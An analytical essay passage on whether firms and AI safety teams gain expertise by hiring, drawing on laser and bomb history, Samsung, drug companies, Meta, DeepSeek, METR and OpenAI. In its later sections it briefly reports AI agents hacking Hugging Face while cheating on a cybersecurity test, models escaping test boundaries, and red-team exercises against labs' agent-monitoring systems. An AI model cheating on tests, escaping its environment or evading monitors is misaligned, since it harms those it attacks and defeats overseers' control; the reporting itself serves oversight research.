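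The historical record therefore supports only a weaker version of the claim that such knowledge is gone for good once its holders are. A complicated skill can be recreated, but the work can take years, and documents shorten it by less than people expect. That is enough to worry an organisation that has one experienced person and plans to rely on her notes.

### The record of what failed

Organisations also learn what doesn't work, but they publish much less about it than about what does. A scientist at the laboratory that invented the TEA laser told Collins that an article always contains enough to show that its authors have done something, but never enough for anyone else to repeat it.

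A recruit can bring some of this knowledge with her, which can save time. Suppose a team has 20 plausible ways to build a test, and exactly one works. Trying them in random order takes (20 + 1) ÷ 2 = 10.5 attempts on average. If a recruit remembers ten that failed, the average falls to (10 + 1) ÷ 2 = 5.5, and if she remembers the one that worked, the team needs only one attempt.

Knowing what succeeded is therefore more useful than knowing what failed, as long as the job stays the same. Information from Fuchs and an official American report, for example, let the Soviet team pursue fewer approaches in parallel. When the job changes and the old method stops working, the list of failures may become more useful, provided it explains why each attempt failed.

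Knowing that something failed can mislead people who don't know why. The British group that gave up on its exact copy of a working laser wrongly concluded that the design didn't work. Anyone who hired a member of that group might have rejected a good design.

Memory is also a poor substitute for measurements. Members of the British bomb team had seen many experiments at Los Alamos, but the detailed numerical results stayed there, and Britain had to repeat the experiments. American weapons designers did not use a new computer program until it could reproduce the results of earlier tests. A designer who left might remember that an explosion had been disappointing, but she would need the figures to check a program against it.

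The same limitation would apply to incidents with AI models. Someone who has worked at a frontier lab might remember three occasions when a model got round a safeguard, but people tend to remember failures better than the number of runs. Her new colleagues would need both numbers to estimate how often this happens, and three failures in 300 runs call for a very different response from three in 300,000.

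### What a recruit may not take

A recruit may not be free to use everything she remembers from her old job, because some of it may be a trade secret. Under US law, a trade secret is roughly information that is valuable because competitors don't have it, and that its owner has taken reasonable steps to keep secret. Source code, training data and unpublished test results can qualify, but an employee's general skill does not, even if she acquired all of it at her old employer's expense.

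A recruit cannot rely on the defence that she carried the information in her head instead of on a disk. If she did what the British team did, and wrote down her old employer's methods from memory, she might be taken to court. Skill is also hard to distinguish from secrets, as Arrow's doubts about owning information would suggest. "Long leads cause trouble" sounds like skill, and an exact list of lengths sounds more like a secret, but much useful knowledge lies in between.

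The law on when she may start work varies by place. California, where OpenAI and Anthropic have their headquarters, enforces almost no non-compete agreements against employees. English courts may enforce one if it protects a legitimate interest and goes no further than is reasonable. Business Insider reported in April 2025 that Google DeepMind had held some of its UK staff to non-competes of up to a year while continuing to pay them. A long notice period can have a similar effect if the employer tells the person to stay at home. After a year away from frontier models, a tester still has her judgement, but her knowledge of what the models can do is rather out of date because the field changes quickly.

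In September 2025 xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, sued OpenAI in federal court in California, alleging that it had hired xAI employees to obtain trade secrets, including source code. In February 2026 the judge dismissed the complaint but allowed xAI to file an amended one. The judge dismissed it because it accused former employees of taking material but did not adequately allege that OpenAI had encouraged them to or had used what they took. The ruling did not decide whether anyone had taken anything, but it illustrates that hiring a competitor's staff does not by itself make the new employer liable. A small safety organisation might still avoid a promising candidate for fear of a lawsuit, because even a successful defence can be expensive.

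### What might replace it

These studies are about cars, radios, lasers and bombs, so we can only infer how they apply to AI safety. The closest equivalent of the assembly line is probably the test harness, the software that runs a model through a series of tests and records its answers. An old harness may contain dozens of small corrections whose reasons nobody remembers. A new team can start with an open-source tool such as Inspect, which the UK government's AI Security Institute released in 2024, but the team will have to find out for itself which corrections its tests need.

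Training infrastructure is closer to the bomb programme, because it combines machines and software with many people who each understand a part. A team that only tests finished models may need very little of this infrastructure. A team that wants to train models to study how dangerous behaviour develops will need much more, and can rent computers more easily than it can hire people who know why the last training run failed.

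A recruit's memory is hardly a substitute for access to unreleased models. She may know how last year's model behaved, but a team can test the next one only if its developer provides access. The developer's staff also have to answer questions, deliver the right version and take the results seriously. If she has friends among them, that should help, but they can't agree to delay a release on their employer's behalf.

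The table sets out these matches. All of them are inferences, and so are the replacements.

| What stays behind | Closest kind of knowledge | What a recruit might still bring | What could replace the rest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test harness | Learning built into plant and procedure | Ideas for tests and a sense of common faults | An open-source tool, with local corrections rebuilt through use |
| Training infrastructure | Skill spread over many people | Her own part, and some idea of the others | Rented computers and licensed software; a team move for some of the skill |
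| Unreleased models | Material the recruit may not take | General experience of earlier models | An access agreement with the developer |
| Incident history | The record of what failed | The incidents she remembers and may discuss | An access agreement that covers records, or years of the team's own |
| Working relations with model builders | Routines and knowledge of who knows what | Personal contacts | New relations built through joint work; a team move keeps only those within the team |

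## Have late entrants caught up by hiring?

A company with enough money can hire experts and also buy much of what they leave behind at their old employers. Samsung did both in 1983, when it began to make advanced memory chips, years after American and Japanese firms. In 1994 it became the first company to develop a 256M chip, which stores about 256 million bits. Song and colleagues describe this in their companion paper on Korea and Taiwan, which draws on interviews they carried out in both countries in 1999 and 2000.

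Korea as a whole caught up too. In 1983, Germany received 110 US semiconductor patents and Korea none. In 1997, Korea received 386 and Germany 155. Hiring clearly played a part, but Samsung was spending heavily on other things at the same time, so it is hard to say how large a part.

### Samsung's recruits

Samsung's chairman, Byung-Chull Lee, began by hiring one technical adviser, Im-Sung Lee, who had worked for General Electric, IBM and Sharp. The adviser helped Samsung hire another four experienced Korean engineers from the United States, and these early recruits helped plan which technology to acquire. A firm without experts is badly placed to judge them, but it can hire one and let that person help choose the rest, although a poor first choice could lead to more poor choices.

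In the same year, Samsung opened a laboratory in Silicon Valley called SSI. The lab recruited designers and production engineers from firms such as IBM, Intel and National Semiconductor, and in its peak year it hired 260 local engineers. Many were Koreans who had come to the United States for graduate degrees and stayed because there was little work for them in Korea. The lab let Samsung employ some who were willing to work for a Korean company but not to live in Korea. Korean chip makers sometimes paid these recruits three or four times as much as their own chief executives.

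Samsung's first product was a 64K chip, which stores about 64,000 bits. American and Japanese competitors predicted that Samsung could not produce one within three years. SSI played a key role in mastering the design and production process, which took only six months after Samsung announced it was entering the business. Ten months later, the lab had its own design for the next generation, the 256K chip, which Song and colleagues say was better than the design Samsung had licensed from another company.

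Recruits led much of the later work. Dae-Je Jin, who had worked in one of IBM's semiconductor labs, led the team that developed Samsung's 64M chip. Hyundai, a Korean rival, later tried to hire Jin and another important engineer away. Samsung's chairman took the matter to the President of Korea, who made both engineers return, a remedy most companies don't have when they lose a recruit.

An internal Samsung document lists the 36 people who led development teams in 1989. Fourteen had worked overseas, including 12 who had both worked for US companies and earned US graduate degrees. Another 14 had US graduate degrees but had never worked for a US company. The other eight had neither studied nor worked abroad. So 28 of the 36 had studied or worked overseas, but half of those had gained a university education there, not experience at another chip maker.

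### Did they build on what they knew?

Song and colleagues looked for signs that recruits used their old knowledge in their later patents. They searched for people who had patented semiconductor inventions first in the United States and then in Korea or Taiwan, and found 78 probable matches by name. After removing doubtful cases, such as very common names, they were left with 28 engineers, who had 72 patents from before the move and 82 from after it.

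The later patents cited 572 earlier ones. The researchers matched each earlier patent with a control patent that the engineer had not cited, from the same class and a similar date. They then counted how many patents in each group came from the engineer's former employer and how many came from the region where she had worked.

| Source of the earlier patent | Share of cited patents | Share of controls | t-statistic |
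|---|---|---|---|
| The engineer's former employer | 8.39% | 3.49% | 3.52 |
| The region of her former job | 19.76% | 17.13% | 1.15 |

About 48 of the cited patents came from former employers, compared with about 20 of the controls. A t-statistic above roughly 2 is usually considered significant, so the result for employers qualifies and the one for regions does not. Song and colleagues conclude that engineers can take a firm's knowledge abroad but are less able to take a region's. The claim about regions goes a little beyond the data. The regional gap is 2.6 percentage points, plus or minus about 4.5, so the true gap could be as large as the one for employers.

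The test uses only patents on which the recruits were inventors, so it doesn't show that anyone else learned from them. It also probably misses most of the engineers who joined SSI and stayed in California, since it includes only people who later patented in Korea or Taiwan. And because all 572 citations come from 28 people with their own citing habits, the t-statistic overstates the strength of the evidence.

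### What else Samsung had

Samsung bought designs as well as hiring designers. Leading chip makers, including NEC, Toshiba, Texas Instruments and Intel, all refused to license their memory technology to it. Micron Technology, then a start-up in financial trouble, agreed to license its designs and masks for 64K and 256K chips. (A mask is a kind of stencil for printing a circuit onto silicon.) Samsung also licensed a production process from Sharp in Japan. Micron was very reluctant to reveal any know-how that might help Samsung develop later chips, so Samsung probably learned much more from the licence about what to make than about why the design worked.

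Equipment makers helped Samsung with manufacturing. Samsung was the first memory-chip company to adopt machines for 6-inch silicon wafers, and later for 8-inch ones. The equipment makers wanted to prove that their new machines would produce a higher share of working chips, so they gave their first customer full technical support. A company with a factory full of older machines would have had less reason to adopt the new ones first.

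Samsung also invested in its own research. In 1987 it spent 12.6% of its sales on research and development, about three times what it paid in royalties, and employed 966 researchers. Only 20 of them had doctorates, mostly from American universities, so these few had to help many colleagues.

Samsung organised joint research, consulting and training between California and Korea, and the California lab trained engineers who had studied only in Korea. From the 1M chip on, the Korean labs did more and more of the development. As Samsung became a world leader, locally trained engineers took a growing share of the key technical posts. This shift is better evidence than the patents that the knowledge spread beyond the recruits, because Samsung would have struggled to hand over the recruits' work if it had still depended on them.

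### How much of the speed came from hiring?

Samsung mastered the chip in six months, when competitors had forecast more than three years, but they may have underestimated it for reasons that had nothing to do with its recruits. For example, they may not have expected anyone to sell it a licence. The chip was also Micron's design. Samsung's research spending in 1987 can't explain the speed, because it came four years later, but it may help explain the company's later lead.

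Nobody knows how long Samsung would have taken without either the recruits or the licence. Suppose it would have taken 36 months with neither, 30 with the recruits alone, 24 with the licence alone and six with both. Hiring would then save six months without the licence (36 − 30) and 18 months with it (24 − 6). Both figures are correct, so there is no single answer to how much of the 30 months saved by having both (36 − 6) is due to hiring.

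The numbers are invented, but the real case was probably similar. Micron held back know-how, and engineers who had made chips elsewhere could supply some of it. Without Micron's designs, the same engineers would have had to start from memory, as the British bomb designers did.

The 256K chip is stronger evidence of what the recruits contributed. Samsung already had the right to use Micron's 256K design, so it didn't need its own just to enter that market. By producing a better design, the lab showed that Samsung's people could now design chips themselves. Hiring may therefore have done more to make Samsung independent than to speed it up in the first year.

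The number of recruits doesn't seem to have decided which Korean company led. Hyundai evidently didn't lack people. It opened its own Silicon Valley lab in 1983 and at one time employed 430 local engineers there, more than Samsung hired in its peak year. The two figures aren't quite comparable, though, and Song and colleagues don't compare the companies' progress in detail.

Memory chips may also have been an unusually good business to enter late. Irwin and Klenow found that experience with one generation of chips helped only weakly with the next. If so, a company lost little by missing the earlier generations. Song and colleagues studied Korea and Taiwan because both had caught up, so their case studies can't show how often companies hire foreign engineers and still fail to catch up.

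### Taiwan's returning engineers

Taiwan used a similar mix of hiring, licences and research, but its government took the lead. It founded a research institute, ITRI, in 1973, and an electronics organisation within it, ERSO, in 1974. A committee of ethnic Chinese engineers working in the United States advised on the plan. ERSO licensed foreign technology, learned to use it, and then turned successful projects into companies, supplying them with staff, equipment and technology. The chip makers UMC and TSMC both began this way, with teams that moved to the new company and took their equipment with them.

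Taiwan also made it easier for engineers to come home. The science park that the government opened at Hsinchu in 1980 introduced bilingual teaching in some schools for returning engineers' children. Its administrators ran an office in Silicon Valley and kept a database of Taiwanese engineers there, which they shared with companies in Taiwan. By 1998, more than 3,000 returned engineers worked for companies in the park, and returnees had founded 109 of its 222 Taiwanese companies.

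Many returnees kept in touch with friends and former colleagues in the United States and asked them for technical advice. A few left their families in California and flew back and forth several times a month. These contacts may have kept the returnees' knowledge up to date for longer than that of a recruit who breaks completely with her old employer.

Korea and Taiwan could draw on an unusual supply of experts. A 1965 US law had opened immigration to people with scarce skills, and many of the best engineering students from both countries went to study in the United States and stayed. Two decades later they had experience, and some had reasons to leave. Taiwanese engineers, for example, often found that American firms would not promote them to senior posts. A late entrant whose potential recruits are happy in their jobs would probably pay more and hire fewer of them.

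### Drug companies that changed how they did research

Samsung was building a new business, but an established company may need to change what hundreds of existing scientists do. Drug companies faced this problem in the 1980s. For much of the century they had found drugs by "random screening", testing large numbers of compounds to see what worked. The newer approach started from knowledge of how a disease works. In *Do Firms Change Capabilities by Hiring New People?*, Lacetera, Cockburn and Henderson (2004) asked whether hiring leading scientists helped 21 large drug companies make this change between 1980 and 1994.

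They counted a scientist as a star if she averaged more than five papers a year over any three-year period. Only 936 of 36,314 scientists qualified. To see whether everyone else changed, they calculated the share of people named on a company's patent applications who also published research papers within two years. A high share suggests that the people who invent drugs are also involved in basic science. They excluded the stars' own papers and patents, so a company could not raise its share simply by hiring people who published a lot.

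The average share was 64%. When a company hired four more stars in a year than usual, the share was about four percentage points higher the next year. The gain is modest and, as in the patent studies, a change of direction at the company could explain both the hiring and the higher share.

Lacetera and colleagues tried to address this problem by looking at hiring that was predictable from a company's recent profits. They assumed that a good year lets a company hire more scientists but doesn't otherwise affect how its scientists work. That is debatable, since a richer company can give its scientists more time to write papers. The estimated effect roughly doubled, but it became less precise, and in one version it was no longer statistically significant. The researchers treat the results as consistent with an effect of hiring, not as proof of one.

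One of their regressions suggests that the benefit depended on where a company started. On the model's scale, the effect of each extra star was:

−0.09 + 0.18 × (share of patenting scientists who already published)

This is zero when the share is one half so, taken literally, hiring stars helped only companies where more than half of these scientists already published. It helped a company at 80% about twice as much as one at the average of 64%. The researchers warn that the data can't separate the two coefficients well, so the threshold of one half is not reliable. But a greater benefit at companies with a higher share fits Cohen and Levinthal's theory, and would be discouraging for a late entrant, which by definition starts low. The companies that started furthest behind still caught up faster than the others over the period, so hiring stars can't have been the only way to change.

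The stars mostly came from outside the industry. Lacetera and colleagues could trace the previous employer of about 420 of them, and 91% of these came from universities, hospitals and other non-business organisations. The coefficient for hires from competitors was about five times as large as the coefficient for other hires (0.16 compared with 0.03), but the estimate is imprecise because there were few such hires.

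The first major drug from the new approach reached the market in 1981, but the industry did not complete the change until about 1994.

### Meta's recruits from rival labs

Companies that have fallen behind may be especially keen to hire from competitors. Lacetera and colleagues cite a 2002 study by Rao and Drazin that found this among US mutual fund companies, and found that the hiring helped them launch new products. Meta was in a similar position in 2025, although it was a late entrant only in part of the field because it had trained its own Llama models for some time. Llama 4 had disappointed, and several important Llama researchers had left for competitors. Meta also had no reasoning model, which works through a problem in steps before answering.

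On 30 June 2025 Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, announced a new division, Meta Superintelligence Labs, in a memo to staff that Fortune (2025) published in full. He named 11 researchers Meta had hired and said he wanted its next generation of models to reach the frontier "in the next year or so". Jackson (2025), in *Meta’s New Superintelligence Division*, counted seven recruits from OpenAI, two from Google DeepMind, one from Anthropic and one from Sesame, an AI hardware company.

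By Zuckerberg's account, eight of the 11 had worked on reasoning models, and four of those had worked on the same one, OpenAI's o3. So Meta hired mostly for a line of work that it had committed to but not mastered, and some of the recruits had a project in common. The research on inventors and analysts suggests that both should help. The recruit from Anthropic, Joel Pobar, had previously spent 11 years at Meta, so he presumably had less to learn about the company.

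The recruits had authority. In July 2025 Zuckerberg made Shengjia Zhao, who had come from OpenAI, the division's chief scientist (Wagner, 2025, *Meta says OpenAI hire is superintelligence group chief scientist*).

They also had a great deal of money behind them. Meta planned capital spending of $64 billion to $72 billion in 2025, largely on data centres, compared with $28 billion in 2023. It invested $14.3 billion in the data company Scale AI in a deal that brought in Scale's chief executive, Alexandr Wang, to lead the new division. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said Meta was offering signing bonuses of up to $100 million, but he was losing staff to Meta and so was not a neutral source.

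Axios reported the release of Muse Spark, Meta's first model under Wang, in April 2026, a little over nine months after the memo. A division with new leaders and many new researchers could therefore release a model within a year. The release date doesn't show that Meta had reached the frontier, because its rivals were also improving their models. Showing that would require independent test scores for Muse Spark and the best rival models of the same month. Meta's own figures would be a poor substitute, since critics had accused it of publishing misleading benchmark results for Llama 4.

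Even a large improvement over Llama 4 would not be clear evidence that hiring worked. Extreme results are usually followed by more average ones, so a company that reorganises after a very disappointing model will tend to do better next time anyway, just as a top-ranked analyst tends to do worse.

Zuckerberg planned to keep developing Llama while a small new group worked on the next generation of models. This may have let the recruits start quickly, without first changing how everyone else worked. It may also have given most of Meta's existing researchers fewer chances to learn from the recruits, although he intended to move some of those researchers into the new group.

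Meta was still hiring from rivals more than a year later. In August 2026, Fried (2026) reported in *Meta hires OpenAI veteran Luke Metz* that Metz had joined the division. He had returned to OpenAI only earlier that year, after a period at Thinking Machines Lab, another AI company. People were also leaving Meta. In September, Albergotti (2026) reported in *AI researcher Andrew Tulloch is leaving Meta* that Tulloch had put off his departure until the company launched a new family of models and an assistant, both called Muse. These two cases don't show how many of the 2025 recruits stayed. But if moves like Metz's are common, colleagues may have only months to learn from a recruit.

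### DeepSeek's home-trained staff

DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company founded in 2023, got close to the leading American labs with a very different staff. Its R1 reasoning model unsettled financial markets in January 2025. In *A Deep Peek into DeepSeek AI’s Talent and Implications for US Innovation*, Zegart and Johnston (2025) used a public catalogue of research publications to trace the careers of the people who wrote the company's first five papers.

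The five papers had 223 authors, and the catalogue gave past affiliations for 201 of them. Of these, 111 (55%) had been affiliated only with institutions in China. Another 49 had at some time been affiliated with a US institution, 31 of them for just one year. The Hoover Institution's June 2026 update covers seven papers and 356 authors. The share with careers only in China had barely changed, at 145 of 271 authors (53.5%).

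These percentages include people who did not do research. The paper on DeepSeek's V3 model, for instance, credits 30 of its 197 authors with data annotation and 17 with business and compliance work. Of the 31 people who contributed to every paper, whom the researchers call the Key Team, only ten had careers entirely in China. Most of the rest had presumably studied or worked abroad, so foreign experience may have mattered more at the centre of the company than the overall figure suggests.

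The catalogue may also confuse people who share a name. It lists some people who had just written a DeepSeek paper as currently affiliated with American medical institutions, including Boston Children's Hospital, which seems odd. Some may have been outside collaborators. But if others were mistaken for someone with the same name, the analysis overstates the staff's foreign ties, and the share trained only in China is higher than it reports.

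Zegart and Johnston reject the idea that DeepSeek succeeded with inexperienced people. They point out that members of DeepSeek's Key Team had a median of 501 citations, compared with 338 for the 265 authors listed on the document OpenAI published with its o1 model. But this compares DeepSeek's core team with everyone on OpenAI's list. The median for all DeepSeek authors was 249, lower than OpenAI's. Citations also measure academic reputation, and someone could be very good at training large models without having published much.

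The Key Team may be more important for its stability than for its citations. The update also counts 31 people, this time on all seven papers. Anyone on all seven was on the first five, so if both counts use the same rules, they must be the same 31 people. In that case, a core group worked together from the first paper in January 2024 to the latest in April 2026, long enough to learn a good deal from its own work. (The rules may have changed, since the update uses a stricter criterion for including authors and gives a different figure for the Key Team's earlier citations. Papers can also credit people who have since left.)

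DeepSeek might still have learned by hiring. Someone who has never left China could have spent five years at another Chinese AI company, and a catalogue of publications would not show that job if she published nothing there. DeepSeek's staff could also read what foreign labs published. So the analysis gives good reason to think the company did not depend on recruits from American labs, but it does not show how much the staff had learned elsewhere.

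### Comparing the two AI companies

Meta and DeepSeek differed in many ways besides Meta's greater reliance on hiring, so comparing their results doesn't show how much hiring helped.

| | Meta | DeepSeek |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | Its own Llama models, but no reasoning model by mid-2025 | A new company in 2023 |
| Staff | Recruits from rivals, added to a large existing AI staff | More than half of the authors with known careers had worked or studied only in China |
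| Money | $64–72 billion of planned capital spending in 2025 | Computing that outside experts valued at about half a billion dollars |
| Result | Muse Spark, about nine months after the memo | R1, within about two years of the company's founding |

Meta and DeepSeek differ in too many ways for a comparison of the two to separate the effect of hiring from the effects of money and earlier experience. Meta's existing team might have released an equally good model by April 2026 if it could have spent as much. DeepSeek might have produced R1 sooner with a few people from OpenAI.

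DeepSeek is nonetheless a counterexample to the claim that a newcomer must recruit from the American frontier labs to get close to them. But one case isn't enough to judge how often other companies would succeed in the same way, and DeepSeek became well known because it did unusually well.

A more informative comparison would cover many AI companies and record whom each one hired, what computing power it had and how independent testers scored its models before and after the hires. It would have to include companies that recruited from the leading labs and still released nothing competitive, which are harder to find because they attract much less attention than Meta or DeepSeek.

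## Can a new AI safety team recruit its way to competence?

Meta's recruits could at least release a model. A new safety team usually has less to show, because its best result may be that an accident doesn't happen, and outsiders seldom learn what it advised. Its members' previous jobs are a poor guide to its competence, since they mostly show who was willing to hire them. It is more useful to ask what the team must be able to do, and how much of that ability a recruit can bring with her.

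### From a test to a changed release

Suppose an AI company wants to know whether its next model could help someone hack a bank. Its safety team has to design a test for this, run it on the company's own systems and interpret the result. If the result is bad, the team also has to get the release changed. An independent evaluator does much the same work from outside the company.

Designing a test depends mostly on a person's skill, and there is some evidence that test designs work outside the organisation that made them. In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their internal safety tests on the other's models. The tests covered problems such as hallucinations and jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to ignore its rules). But both companies used models that were already public, so the exercise provides little evidence about testing an unreleased model inside a rival's systems.

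Running a test depends more on tools and access. The tester needs the model, plenty of computing power and a test environment that the model can't get out of. OpenAI (2026) disclosed in August that recent models had acted outside the intended boundaries of tests at two outside partners. It blamed the partners' configurations and controls in combination with the models' growing abilities. The partners presumably employed people who knew how to test models, but a test environment that contained earlier models may not contain more capable ones.

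To judge a result, the team needs both skill and access to information from the model's developer. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how humans might lose control of AI, told NPR (*This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, 2026) that it is "very difficult" to learn much from results beyond the specific settings tested. It helps to know how the developer trained the model and which safeguards will surround it. When METR (2025), a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by its own models, it used internal documents, written answers and staff interviews as well as published evidence.

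Whether a recruit can get a release changed depends mainly on her standing within the company. OpenAI says that outside assessments have shaped its deployment decisions, but OpenAI still made those decisions. A recruit can write an excellent memo in her first week, but her colleagues may be free to ignore it.

| Task | The person's skill | Tools and access | Standing in the company |
|---|---|---|---|
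| Design a test | Most of what the task needs | Earlier tests to learn from | Little |
| Run it | Spotting faults in the set-up | Most of what the task needs | Enough to get the model in time |
| Judge the result | A large part | Training records, and staff who can explain them | Enough to get full answers |
| Get a release changed | A clear argument | Evidence for it | Most of what the task needs |

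The weights in the table are a judgement and would vary between companies. If they are roughly right, recruiting helps most with the first task and least with the last.

### How much experience is there to catch up on?

A late entrant has less to catch up on in AI safety than in most industries. Samsung entered a business in which American and Japanese firms had worked for years, whereas METR describes 2023 as its first full year of operation. A team founded in 2026 can read about many of the established teams' methods and download open-source test software. It can also use other companies' safety policies, which METR lists and compares, to write a plausible one of its own before hiring anyone.

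Some of the experience a new team lacks may not be very good. In July 2025 the UK AI Security Institute criticised tests for scheming, which check whether a model secretly does things its developers don't want. Transformer's *Are AI scheming evaluations broken?* reports that the institute found many of these tests relied on anecdotes and lacked hypotheses and control conditions. It compared them to studies from the 1970s that were too quick to conclude that chimpanzees could use sign language. If this is right, the best person to design such a test might be a psychologist who has run careful experiments and never worked at an AI company.

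The limited experience available also becomes outdated quickly. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) notes that many earlier evaluations treated models like chatbots, prompting them as a user would. That isn't enough to evaluate models that carry out long tasks with software tools.

If methods go out of date within a year, a recruit's knowledge soon loses value, but so does the incumbents' lead. So the ageing of methods, often given as a reason why recruiting can't work, would also help newcomers. A new team would then need a steady supply of new knowledge more than a large stock of old knowledge. One hire won't provide that supply, but continuing access to new models might.

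Two short exercises suggest that differences between labs' systems matter less than one might expect, at least for some work. This partly answers the other common objection, that a recruit has to start again at each new lab. In March 2026 METR reported that one of its staff had spent three weeks attacking part of the system that Anthropic uses to monitor AI agents (models that act on their own) inside the company, and had found several new vulnerabilities. In October it reported a similar three-week exercise at OpenAI, in which one person from METR and one from Redwood also found new vulnerabilities.

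So experienced people can do useful work on an unfamiliar lab's systems within weeks. But finding a vulnerability is an unusually favourable task for a newcomer, because one is enough to succeed and anyone can check that it works. To show that a system is secure, she would have to know every way into it, including those nobody thought to show her. The two companies also had to give the testers access and decide afterwards what to fix.

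### Two organisations with roots in OpenAI

Anthropic is the best-known example of a team moving together in AI. In 2021 a group that included Dario Amodei, OpenAI's vice president of research, left OpenAI and founded the company. It published its first papers on making language models safer that December, and released its Claude model in March 2023. In September 2023 it published its Responsible Scaling Policy. The policy requires additional safeguards as models reach set levels of capability and risk, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*.

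Producing research within a year is quick, and it fits the evidence that star analysts who moved with teammates kept up their performance. But Anthropic's founders didn't have to persuade an existing company to listen to them. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) says that Anthropic has at many points given up revenue or part of its commercial lead for its mission. Critics might dispute his account, but he could make such choices because he ran the company. If five people from a rival joined a company's safety team next month, the team would have much of the founders' skill but none of that authority.

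The experience of Anthropic's founders did not make every later judgement sound either. Many people regard the company as strong on safety, and it was five years old when it argued, in its February 2026 risk report, that the risk of catastrophe from its models automating research and development was very low. METR (2026) reviewed that part of the report with access to some of Anthropic's unpublished material and did not think it adequately supported its conclusion, though the conclusion could still be true.

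Beth Barnes, a former OpenAI researcher, started METR in 2022 as a project called ARC Evals within the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit founded by Paul Christiano, who had also worked at OpenAI. By March 2023 the project had tested early versions of GPT-4 and Claude before their release. That December, it became a separate organisation and took its present name.

A new team with a few people from a frontier lab was testing frontier models within about a year. This is probably the best single example in favour of recruiting, though it is hard to know which part of the founders' background mattered. They may have known how to test models, or they may have known people at the labs who trusted them with an unreleased model. A team with equally skilled staff but no such contacts might have waited much longer for its first model.

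METR has learned a good deal from its own work since then, and it has kept hiring. It advertised for machine learning engineers in 2024. In early 2026, according to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all gave it access to their most capable internal models. In August 2026 it announced that it had raised about $71 million in commitments over six months. What its founders learned at OpenAI does not account for all of this.

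Even METR's staff have struggled with some newer problems. In July 2026 a large group of OpenAI's agents hacked into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while trying to cheat on a cybersecurity test. Two people from METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood investigated. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that they had six days on site, and so much material that they gave much of the analysis to AI agents, which they considered far less reliable than human researchers. (The magazine's parent organisation has sued OpenAI, so it isn't a neutral observer, but the investigators' own report acknowledged the problem.)

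A larger staff could have read more of the material. But Greenblatt also admitted that there were few good approaches for understanding what many agents are doing when they work together, and a team can't recruit knowledge that nobody has yet.

### OpenAI's head of preparedness

In December 2025 OpenAI advertised for a "head of preparedness" at a base salary of up to $555,000. On 3 February 2026 its chief executive, Sam Altman, announced that the job had gone to Dylan Scandinaro, who had worked on an AI safety team at Anthropic (Tang, 2026, *OpenAI fills safety job listed at $555,000 with hire from rival Anthropic*). His responsibilities included making sure that OpenAI develops and deploys its systems safely.

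*OpenAI hires Anthropic's Dylan Scandinaro to lead AI safety*, in The Decoder, reports that Altman called Scandinaro "by far the best candidate", as an employer naturally would of someone he has just hired. The salary shows how much OpenAI wanted to fill the post. Neither the praise nor the salary shows how well Scandinaro could do the job or what he brought from Anthropic.

We would learn more from what changed afterwards, such as which tests the team added, how soon it added them and whether its advice delayed any release. The one conspicuous event in OpenAI's safety record that summer, the Hugging Face attack, came about five months after his appointment. Neither an attack nor a quiet summer could prove whether the hire had worked, because either might have happened under any head of preparedness, and a large company probably can't rebuild its controls in five months.

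His standing within the company may matter more than his experience. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *OpenAI Recruits Anthropic AI Safety Veteran Amid Senior Staff Departures* reports that internal projects were struggling to compete with ChatGPT for computing credits and approvals. The article is about long-term research at OpenAI, not safety testing specifically, but a safety team needs computing power and approvals too. California sued OpenAI in November, and ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes the state's attorney general as blaming an "internal culture" that put growth and rapid development ahead of safety. That claim has not yet been tested in court, but if it is correct, OpenAI did not mainly lack expertise, and one expert could not have solved the problem.

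Research on other industries adds a smaller worry. Claims adjusters at InsurCo seemed to bring habits as well as skill from their old employers. A recruit used to Anthropic's procedures might expect colleagues at OpenAI to raise problems in ways they don't, but might also notice bad habits that OpenAI's staff no longer see. Both are guesses, and no public evidence shows which is closer to the truth.

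### Published policies at Meta and xAI

Meta and xAI had both published safety policies by February 2025, when METR listed them alongside those of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and others. A few months later, Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Report Summer 2025* (2025) graded seven companies on how they managed AI risks. Anthropic got the highest grade, a C+, while Meta and xAI each got a D. The institute campaigns for much stricter control of AI, and its expert reviewers set a high standard. Even so, the grades suggest that a company can publish a safety policy without having a strong safety programme.

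The two companies also differed in how far they opened their internal systems. Meta took part in METR's pilot in early 2026, but xAI did not. METR's *Featured Research* does list xAI among the companies that have provided access to models, so xAI doesn't refuse all contact with evaluators.

This evidence doesn't show whether either company's safety recruits were any good. Two capable people could write a respectable policy by working from other companies' policies. A grade reflects what a company discloses and what its leaders permit, as well as what its staff can do. A low grade could therefore mean that a company lacks experts, or that it has them and doesn't take their advice.

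Separating these explanations would require knowing when safety staff arrived and left, and whether the company's tests and releases changed afterwards. If its safety tests got worse soon after two people resigned, that would be some evidence that they hadn't passed on their knowledge, whereas if the tests carried on as before, their colleagues had probably learned enough to manage. Meta's recruitment from rivals in 2025 can't be used to answer this question, because it was for building models.

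### Learning inside a lab without hiring from it

An evaluator can also gain experience of a lab by working inside it for a while, without changing employer. In September 2026, Amodei argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that AI companies should improve their models more slowly. As a first step, he proposed embedded evaluators, outside staff with ongoing access similar to an employee's. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, the evaluators would check whether a company follows its own safety practices, report incidents and help to assess how it trains its models. Anthropic committed to this, and Altman said OpenAI would do the same.

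ITPro's *Anthropic moves fast on AI safety concerns with Accenture “embedded evaluator” partnership* reported that Anthropic named Faculty, a specialist AI business owned by the consultancy Accenture, as its first embedded evaluator while the terms were "still being worked out". In early October, Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* cited two people familiar with the talks who said Anthropic and OpenAI had both sought significant control over what evaluators could publish. Anthropic said this did not accurately describe all of its discussions, and OpenAI said it was not seeking to approve the full text of reports.

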